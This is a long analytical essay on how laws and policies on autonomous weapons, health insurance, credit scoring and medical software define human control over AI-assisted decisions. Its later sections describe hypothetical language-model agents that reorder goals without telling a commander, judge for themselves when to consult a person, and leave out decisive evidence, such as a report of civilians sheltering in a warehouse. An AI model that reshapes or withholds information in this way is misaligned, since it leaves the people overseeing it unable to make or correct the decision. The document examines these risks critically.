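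Much of this is less controversial than it sounds. Norway, which wanted stronger language, also denied that human control has to be constant and direct, and the ICRC also derives the requirement to control a weapon's effects from existing law. The disagreement is about what existing law demands. Türkiye can accept every sentence on human control without taking on any new obligations, whereas the ICRC believes that states' existing obligations are already considerable. A consensus report that both can sign does not settle that question. Türkiye's statement is one state's interpretation and does not bind the others.

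### Which systems the UN text covers

These requirements apply only to systems that count as lethal autonomous weapons. The June 2026 draft, discussed in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, defines these as any combination of weapons and linked technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in. The article calls the ability to select a target the core of the definition because that ability separates autonomous weapons from decision-support tools. It also says the experts gave strikingly little attention to what selecting a target means.

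On the last day the chair recorded the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." He also said that the people planning or carrying out an attack have selected the targets if they have themselves determined a specific group, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon.

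Agent Network, as the Department of War describes it, falls outside this definition because it neither selects nor strikes targets by itself. The invented brigade's system is harder to classify. Its commander had named only a category of target. Agents picked out the vehicle and attacked it, with only the major's approval in between.

If the software could have carried on without her, the chair's capability test would seem to bring the whole arrangement under the UN text, even when she did approve. If it could not, the answer depends on whether she "determined" the target herself by approving a vehicle that agents had found, checked and ranked. The chair's explanation doesn't settle this. An army that wants to stay outside the definition has a reason to say that she determined the target, and to keep an approval step however little the person approving can see.

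### Two more years of talks

The ICRC accepted the July draft of the report as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at significant risk of unlawful attack. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons.

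The second addition would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and lose that status once they get off. A weapon programmed in the morning to attack the bus may reach it in the afternoon, when it is full of civilians. A tank's military nature does not change like this, so a decision made in advance to attack one is less likely to go out of date. The restriction would not help, however, if the system mistook a crop sprayer for a rocket launcher, as in the farmyard example.

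Support for a treaty is broad, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block agreement. Counts of supporting states measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September, 70 of them members of the convention. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 states backed binding rules in November. The ICRC cites 163 states that supported a call in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument.

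Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion would not resolve what three years of it had left open. In a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate and warned that armies were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons.

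Russia replied that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that international law already applies in full, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. The United States said the group needed more time on how existing law applies and on when states must review a modified weapon, but it did not reject further work. India was concerned that rules might stigmatise the technology and obstruct legitimate research.

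The argument over "human determination" shows that the opponents and their critics read existing law differently, which makes the opponents' claim that this law is enough less persuasive. But a treaty that the United States, Russia and Israel refuse to join would not bind some of the armies most likely to use these weapons. For this reason, South Africa warned against moving the talks to another forum, even though it wanted a negotiating mandate.

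The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. It gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

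### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has had its own rule since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over ...". It does not require a person to approve each target. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must use them with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

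In a working paper for the UN talks in 2018, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term. The right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgement over the use of force also does not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander who understands an automatic air defence gun and decides when to switch it on may have exercised enough judgement.

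The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before the armed forces can use them. Some types are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against fast attacks. So officials exercise much of the human judgement long before there is a target, when they review test results, safeguards and the intended use.

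Unlike the UN definition, the directive expressly mentions software that ranks targets. It allows autonomous functions in a semi-autonomous weapon to find, identify and prioritise potential targets and draw the operator's attention to them, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision about which ones to engage. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review unless they also have an autonomous mode.

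The major's approval therefore carries considerable legal weight. It makes the brigade's weapon semi-autonomous rather than autonomous, which exempts it from the senior review that would normally apply. Yet the directive specifies little about what she must know for the selection to count as hers. It also governs weapon systems, so planning software separate from any weapon, as Agent Network apparently is, falls largely under other AI policies.

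A presidential memo of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The old wording is vague enough to have allowed a lot, so a revision could change a great deal without removing the phrase. For example, it could exempt more weapons from the senior review or specify what an operator must be able to see before a selection counts as hers.

The Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write some requirements into law, so that a department could not revise them on its own. It contains provisions on human supervision and intervention, records and a repository of incidents, and it would ban AI from initiating a nuclear launch. Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026, and the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes members weighing additions to it.

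For a blended team, the records may matter more than the supervision. The major was already supervising and could intervene. A duty to keep records would help an investigator much more if it covered what the agents left out of the summary than if it covered only her approval.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, clashed openly over who sets these limits. The military was using Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

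Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explained the second exception in a statement on 26 February. He considered today's most advanced AI too unreliable to select and engage targets with no human involved, and said such weapons need safeguards that do not yet exist. He did not oppose them in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable.

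The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions. On this view, elected leaders and the law determine what the military may do, and a commander cannot depend on a supplier's permission during an operation.

Both sides therefore said they wanted humans involved, but a promise to follow the law is weaker than the exception Anthropic wanted, because Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons once they pass the review, and the department can rewrite the directive. The Pentagon's point about democratic authority is still good, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company could use the same power to block something the public wants. Anthropic's best answer is the narrower claim that a manufacturer may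 refuse to sell a product for uses in which it believes the product is unsafe.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

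OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon just as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The language it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those policies as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen it. This precaution became relevant in practice four months later, with the order to revise the directive.

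Neither company's limit stops its models from proposing targets to a person. Amodei's exception covered weapons that take humans out of the decision entirely. In March 2026 The Washington Post reported that the Maven targeting system, which had Claude built into it, had suggested and prioritised targets for the American strikes on Iran. The year's most public argument about AI and weapons did not cover this use, because it was about fully autonomous weapons, which both sides said they did not currently want.

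### Nuclear launch and the talks with China

Nuclear weapons are the only area where governments have been willing to name the decision that must stay with a human. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. The Senate draft would likewise ban AI from initiating a launch.

A ban on AI initiating a launch is clear but narrow. An AI system could report an incoming attack, estimate how many minutes remain and recommend a response, and a president who accepted all of it would still have initiated the launch. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", which covers the warning and the advice too. By that standard, a person would have to be involved when software selects and ranks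 the options, as well as when the president makes the final decision. The review is a policy statement, however, and a later administration can replace it.

Trump and Xi discussed military AI more generally in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but this did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of the need for some "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

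Bessent's version is the broadest of these formulas, because "military decisions made with AI" would include choosing a target from a ranked list. It is also the easiest to satisfy, since the major was involved in the strike on the farmyard and so, more loosely, was the engineer who set the alert threshold months before.

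## What the rules on medical and other civilian decisions require

When an insurer in California refuses to pay for someone's care, a licensed clinician who understands the medical question must make that decision. This is stricter than Bessent's formula, which requires only that a person be involved. Civilian rules of this kind differ in four ways: which decisions need a person, how qualified that person must be, what they must be able to see, and whether the duty covers every outcome or only the harmful ones.

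### Doctors for refusals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which its supporters call the Physicians Make Decisions Act, covers insurers' reviews of whether care is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The insurer must decide within 72 hours if the patient's life is in serious and imminent danger, and otherwise normally within five business days. If it refuses care, it must give the treating doctor the reviewer's name and direct telephone number.

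The rules on approvals are less strict. Staff who are not clinicians may approve a request, and the ban on software mentions only denials, delays and changes. But one sentence in the act reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians. Read alone, that sentence would include approvals, so there is some doubt about whether software may approve a request on its own.

Federal rules also single out refusals by Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, even in part, a physician or other professional with enough expertise must review the case, according to the regulation in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*. In 2024 the Medicare agency said that plans may use algorithms to assist them, but may not use one that determines coverage from a larger data set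 instead of the patient's own history, her doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes, as reported by the AAMC, which represents US medical schools. The Biden administration also proposed to bar these plans from discriminating when they use AI, but the Trump administration left this out of the final rule for 2026, according to Georgetown CHIR's *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*.

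Singling out refusals makes sense in insurance because a wrong refusal hurts the patient and saves the insurer money, while the insurer has its own reasons to catch a wrong approval. This reasoning does not transfer well to other decisions. In Utah's pilots of AI prescribing, approval means that somebody takes a drug, and triage has no safe default.

An AI agent can also harm a patient by delaying an urgent request instead of refusing it, for example by repeatedly asking the hospital for one more scan report. California's act forbids software to delay care on grounds of medical necessity, and it allows insurers to ask only for information they reasonably need. A 2025 Texas law bans automated systems only from making "adverse determinations", so it may not cover a request that never gets an answer.

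Many patients get no protection from state laws. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, explains that federal law exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from most state insurance rules, and most workers with insurance through their job are in such a plan. Federal law entitles them to a "full and fair" review, but regulators have not yet interpreted what that means when AI does part of it. The state laws may not last. According to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 seeks to override most state efforts to govern AI, though KFF considers it an open question whether the federal government can override consumer protection laws.

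### How much of a refusal software may make

Seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026) by RISE, which runs conferences for health insurers. RISE found that all seven laws share the principle that an algorithm does not make the final decision to deny coverage. But the state laws, as worded, differ widely in what they allow.

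In an invented example, an 81-year-old woman is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing home. Her doctor asks her insurer to cover two more weeks. One of the insurer's AI agents extracts the facts from her file, another compares her with earlier patients and predicts that she can go home on Friday, and a third drafts a refusal. A physician who works for the insurer reads the draft and signs it.

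Nebraska does not allow AI output to be the "sole basis" for judging medical necessity in order to deny, delay or modify care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Iowa has a similar rule and expressly lets AI do the initial review. An insurer in either state could argue that the physician's reading, however brief, was a second basis for the refusal. That argument is even easier to make when several agents are involved, because no single input is then the only one in the file.

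From 2027, Utah will require a refusal to rest on the reviewer's independent medical judgment. A bill in Oklahoma would require less. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) points out that a qualified professional would have to review each determination but could rely on the AI's output instead of exercising independent judgment. The reviewer's signature might therefore be enough in Oklahoma, but it would not be enough in Utah if she had simply adopted the AI's draft. An investigator would have trouble proving whether she had used her own judgment. Two bills in Pennsylvania would make this easier to prove by requiring the reviewer to go through the patient's records and document her own assessment.

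Texas has stricter wording: the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". An earlier draft by the legislators Schwertner and Cook would also have banned systems from suggesting or recommending a refusal, or assisting in one, but the final version omits those words. The insurer can therefore argue that its agents only recommended sending the patient home. Her lawyer can argue that software has at least partly made a decision if a doctor signs its draft unchanged. The state's insurance commissioner may inspect such systems at any time and could find out how often doctors change the drafts.

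California's act is more specific about what the physician must consider, but it leaves open how closely she must examine the case. The California Department of Insurance's guidance on the act, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats who must decide and deals mostly with discrimination, but sets no standard for the review.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

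The US District Court for the District of Minnesota may have to decide who actually made such refusals. The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing her with earlier patients. The families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued in 2023. According to the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to deny coverage in violation of their insurance agreements, and that it overrode physicians' decisions.

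The company denies that the tool makes coverage determinations. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that owns naviHealth, said it is a guide that helps the company tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Other insurers describe their use of AI in similar terms. David Cordani, who runs Cigna, told a congressional committee in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", according to WUSF.

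Both accounts could be true, because a physician may have signed every letter while the tool's estimate decided nearly every case. Checking this would require knowing how often reviewers departed from the estimate and what happened to them when they did. The families allege that the company pressed staff to keep stays close to the prediction and disciplined those who did not. They also allege that more than nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed. If so, those refusals were badly flawed. But very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so the figure does not show how often the tool was wrong overall.

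In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let some of the claims go ahead, all of them about the insurance contract (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The families point to policy documents that say clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, so who made the decisions is itself a legal issue.

The case has since moved slowly. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the families' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May the court reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the suit can proceed as a class action. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, as the *Plaintiffs'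 Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows. The court had not yet decided who made the refusals.

### When a score is the decision

Europe's highest court has ruled on a similar dispute involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to face decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based "solely" on automated processing, with exceptions such as when the person has explicitly consented. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision.

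The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have had the duties of a decision-maker.

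Under the ruling, influence on the outcome matters more than who signs the decision. If the insurer's physician almost never departs from the predicted discharge date, then by the same reasoning the prediction counts as the decision. In a group of agents, the decisive step may come even earlier, when one agent produces an output that the others adopt without checking. The court set no percentage for "strongly", and the GDPR does not govern American insurers or military operations. But the brigade in the launcher case would have difficulty meeting the same test, because the major relied so heavily on her agents.

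The US Department of Homeland Security still uses the word "solely" in its Directive 139-08, which bars officials from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or refusals of government benefits, MeriTalk reports. An officer who has a face-recognition match and one other fact about a suspect satisfies this rule, even if the officer's decision rests almost entirely on the match.

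A 2026 revision of the directive requires human oversight when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, such as effects on civil rights or safety. This duty is narrower than the one in the earlier version, which covered any AI that affected people's safety or rights, and AI used in significant or final decisions. The term "principal" is closer to the European court's test.

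The revision also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the directive, including its prohibitions on certain uses. The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the reasons, and cannot waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy. An arrest would therefore still need the legal grounds the Constitution requires. But the officer can now waive the bar on relying solely on AI, because the department added that safeguard itself.

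### What a clinician must be able to check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has been more specific about what a person must be able to see. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from device regulation. To qualify, the software must make recommendations to health professionals using medical information, such as test results and guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. The professionals must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

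The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how developers can meet this last criterion. They should describe in plain language what information the software needs, how they built and tested it, and what clinical studies found, so that a doctor can judge whether the results apply to her patients. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. Under a comparable rule, the major's screen in the launcher case would have shown the video agent's uncertainty and the age of the images.

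Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from her weight, smoking and test results can avoid device regulation, but one that estimates her risk for the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which the agency thinks increases when people must act urgently. The law firm Cooley criticised the agency in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) for supporting this view with a single paper from 2004. That criticism of the evidence is fair, but the rule can also be justified more simply, because nobody can read a validation study while a patient needs treatment within minutes.

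If software fails the criterion, the FDA regulates it as a device and can require the maker to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. When the clinician cannot check a recommendation, agency reviewers with months to examine the evidence check the software instead. They can judge how well it works in general, but they know nothing about the patient a doctor will use it on.

The 2026 guidance also relaxed a 2022 rule that, as Cooley explains, required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The change is reasonable, because adding poor alternatives to a list does little for a doctor's judgement. But it is now more important that the doctor can see why the software ruled out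 the alternatives.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will impose similar requirements on a much wider range of systems. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

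Article 14 is about what people are able to do. In general it does not require anyone to approve each decision, and it applies to favourable outcomes as well as harmful ones. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unlike the insurance laws, it does not require those people to belong to a particular profession.

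Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these requirements. A developer might try to meet it with a warning in the manual, and knowing about a bias does not remove it. The power to stop the system is less useful in triage than elsewhere, because someone must still rank the casualties after the software halts.

The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if it would be disproportionate, and these are the fields where a false match can lead to an arrest. The safeguard is also weaker if the two checks aren't independent. Two people who look at the same photographs, with the same high score beside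 them, may well make the same mistake.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Until then, Europeans who want to challenge an automated decision must rely mainly on older law, including the GDPR as the court read it in the SCHUFA case.

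### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by automation, some stressed that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others required meaningful human input. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect.

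He argues that the policies therefore give false reassurance. An agency can promise that a person will correct a tool's mistakes, and so adopt one that is too inaccurate or unfair to use alone. If that person fails to correct them, they may take the blame, while attention shifts away from the officials who chose the tool and the company that built it. UnitedHealth's defence would have a similar effect, whatever the facts turn out to be. If nH Predict is only a guide, even serious flaws in it do not show that any refusal was wrong.

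Green wants to replace this reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and present evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. If the agency could not show that its reviewers catch the algorithm's errors, it would have to change the arrangement or give up the algorithm.

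The best reply is that a human decision-maker does more than catch errors. In California, when an insurer refuses treatment, the patient's doctor can telephone the professional responsible and argue with her. A review before adoption, however thorough, can establish how a tool performs on average, but the reviewers cannot learn that a particular patient lives alone on the fourth floor. A court can also question a named decision-maker. Public approval, like a promise of human review, could legitimise a bad tool, perhaps more effectively, because an official could answer every complaint by pointing to the vote.

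Green can accept much of this, because he objects only to oversight without evidence. The FDA's treatment of time-critical software is already fairly close to his proposal, although it involves no public vote. The insurance laws are further from it. California requires insurers to review the accuracy of their tools periodically, but not to test whether the clinicians who sign the refusals notice when a tool is wrong.

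## How agents shape a decision before a person makes it

A clinician who signs a refusal or an officer who approves a strike can notice a tool's mistake only if something in front of them reveals it. When a team of agents has prepared the decision, the information the clinician or officer sees results from a long series of choices, many of them about what to leave out.

### From raw data to one recommendation

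*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how agents could take over data fusion, which means combining data from many sensors and reports into one picture. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, would coordinate the work as the "orchestrator". It reads the goal, plans steps, uses databases and other tools, checks the results, and repeats the cycle until it judges that it has met the goal.

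With older fusion software, engineers decide in advance which events matter, such as a vehicle crossing a perimeter. When sensors disagree, the software probably just shows the reading with the highest confidence score. A commander cannot tell this software halfway through an operation that she now cares about a hostage, but she can tell a language model. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks the system to find out which. The steps below follow that request, with some invented details.

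The orchestrator first splits the request into sub-goals: find all the trucks, keep each one in view, and look for signs of the hostage. The commander did not say whether losing a truck would be worse than searching the wrong one, so the orchestrator decides that when it puts the sub-goals in order. It may reorder them later without telling her, for instance if a radio link fails.

Next the agent chooses its sources from drone video, intercepted calls, a patrol's notes and satellite images of various ages. It may rely less on one type of camera because it has a record of that type doing badly under trees. The officer sees pictures from the sources the agent picked, and nothing on her screen shows that it left others out.

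The sources then disagree, and an agent decides whether the disagreement means anything. Radar shows a truck moving at 45 miles per hour, and a video tracker shows one moving at 38. The agent concludes that both are following the same truck from different angles and with different delays. It is probably right, but if there were two trucks, one has just dropped out of the search, and the officer sees a single track with no sign of the conflict. Davidovic also imagines an agent that notices a mismatch between the vehicles in a drone's video and the fuel order in an intercepted message, and treats it as a clue rather than explaining it away.

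If the evidence seems weak, the orchestrator can send a drone for another look. It can also accept lower confidence, perhaps because its memory includes an earlier case in which shade made a vehicle's colour look different. It decides when to stop looking and when to consult a person. Programmers can write a rule about when to consult someone, but a language model still decides whether the rule applies to the case. The officer doesn't know how often the orchestrator considered consulting her but continued without doing so.

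An agent ranks one truck first because three cameras picked up a little blue there that matches the hostage's clothing. To rank the trucks, the agent had to weigh the chance of finding the hostage against the danger to the soldiers and the time available. The officer sees the order and perhaps a percentage, but not how much weight the agent gave each factor.

Finally, an agent writes the summary: "Hostage probably on truck 3." The summary would read the same whether three cameras had recorded the clothing independently or three agents had passed along one doubtful judgement about a colour.

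### What armed forces have disclosed

Governments have published more about their plans for such systems than about how the systems work. According to Project Ploughshares, the Pentagon hired Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in 2025 to build planning tools and automated workflows for its Thunderforge project. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the department called for "unleashing AI agent development and experimentation" for battle management. Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for orchestration software that lets people command uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

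Anduril already sells Lattice, a platform that connects thousands of sensors and weapons, filters and prioritises their data, and can recommend sending a drone when the data is poor. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that a language model runs Lattice, and she says it is unclear how far armies have gone in using language-model agents for data fusion. Two months after her paper appeared in April 2026, the Department of War launched Agent Network. The launch makes her expectation look sound, although the department has not shown how its agents select and discard evidence.

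The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter who said that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven in the war with Iran. Claude was built into the American version, but that alone does not show that Claude planned its own steps there, as an agent would.

### Two hundred leads, five on the screen

An invented example shows how filtering can decide the outcome even when every agent does its job well. An officer must decide whether to strike a warehouse where a militia may be storing attack drones. Agents have collected 200 leads, including radio intercepts, photographs and informants' reports, and she has time to read five. A filtering agent gives each lead two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that it is true and one for its relevance to the question "Are there drones in the warehouse?" The agent multiplies the two scores and passes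 on the five leads with the highest results.

The fifth-ranked lead is a photograph of a drone crate at the door, with a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In a message ranked much lower, a local aid worker reports that sixty displaced people have been sleeping in the building since Tuesday. The agent gives the message 0.8 for how likely it is to be true but only 0.1 for relevance, because it does not mention drones, so its score is 0.08. Even if the agent had been certain that the message was true, the score would have been 0.1, far too low for the message to reach the officer.

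She checks all five leads, and all five are true. She correctly concludes that the warehouse contains drones, and she approves the strike. If she had read the aid worker's message, she would have refused.

The agent could instead have ranked the leads by how likely each was to change her decision. The five on her screen all support the same conclusion, so she is nearly certain after the second, and the other three barely change her confidence. The message has an 80 per cent chance of being true and would stop the strike if it were, so this ranking would put it first.

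An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the fault. Analysts could check all 200 relevance scores and agree with every one, because the agent correctly answered a question that was narrower than the decision.

Reading a few of the rejected leads would not help much either. If the officer picked ten of the other 195 at random, she would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding the message, and she would need to read 98 for an even chance. Asking "Is anyone living there?" would probably reveal the message at once. A trained officer should ask that, because the law requires her to consider civilians. She is less likely to ask about something unexpected, such as a prisoner exchange planned at the warehouse for the next morning.

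### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic argues that the features that make language-model agents good at this work also take authority away from people. She distinguishes normative authority, which is the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally, from epistemic authority, which is the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices.

She names four features. Initiative lets an agent decide when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person, so both kinds of authority move to the agent. Interpretation lets it decide what an order or a report means. This moves epistemic authority to the agent and makes mistakes harder to trace, because language models are opaque and their output varies partly by chance. Goal-directedness means the agent turns a commander's intent into sub-goals of its own, which may no longer match what the commander wanted. Dynamic memory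 changes the context in which the agent interprets everything else. An agent may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, who cannot tell whether it knew something the observer didn't or made a mistake.

People want a human in the kill chain for different purposes, such as safety, responsibility or dignity. Davidovic thinks all of these require, at a minimum, that human judgement be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome. She means explanation in the everyday sense, as the factors people would mention first if asked why a strike happened. The data and how somebody combined it usually explain why one target was hit and another was not. If agents combined the data, human judgement is missing from the most important part of the explanation, even if a person approved the strike at the end.

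She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use language-model agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. She does not extend this conclusion to every military use of agents.

The warehouse strike fits Davidovic's argument well. It happened because there were drones in the building and because nobody told the officer about the people sleeping there, an omission caused by an agent. But the officer would have refused if all five leads had turned out to be false, so the officer's judgement is part of the explanation, though a smaller part than the rule suggests. Davidovic's conclusion follows only if human judgement has to be present in the largest part of the explanation. Her claim that everyone agrees human judgement is needed is also too strong, since Israel told the UN experts that humanitarian law does not require human determination.

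### Three objections and her replies

People may already have exercised their judgement when they developed and tested the agents, and participants in the UN talks accept that some human control can come before a weapon's use. Davidovic agrees that a person need not decide every step, but she thinks human judgement is at some point too far removed from the outcome to serve its purpose. When agents rewrite goals and change plans based on memory, neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can explain what happened.

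She offers no measure of how far is too far, though she concedes that this is one of the most important questions in the debate. Testers could supply part of a measure by changing the commander's instructions, running the agents again on the same data and checking whether the recommendation changes as the commander would expect. If the officer at the warehouse had asked for drones "and any sign of civilians", the message would have scored far higher, so whoever worded the request is also part of the explanation for its score. Davidovic's reply is most convincing for agents that respond erratically, or not at all, to changes in their instructions.

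Another defence is that people can supervise the agents while they work. Davidovic takes this more seriously and accepts that true human oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgement. But she thinks agents process too much, too fast, for anyone to follow without another AI system, which would also have to make interpretations. The supervisor would then be judging whether the monitoring software was working properly rather than whether people were sleeping in the warehouse. She leaves open whether that could be enough.

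An agent can shape a decision by leaving information out, even when a person has the final say. The most familiar objection is that the person still makes the decision. One reply compares the agent to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene of a murder and that the accused owns the same type of gun as the killer. The officer leaves out that a video supports the man's alibi, and the prosecutor charges him. Most people would explain the charging of an innocent man by what the officer left out, not by the prosecutor's signature on the papers.

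In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) distinguish five levels of autonomy. At the second level, the software only advises and a person still has the main authority, but they argue that the way the software frames the options begins to shape what she perceives before she deliberates. They say early uses in surveillance and reconnaissance have shown this, but give no figures.

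### Would the argument count against human staff?

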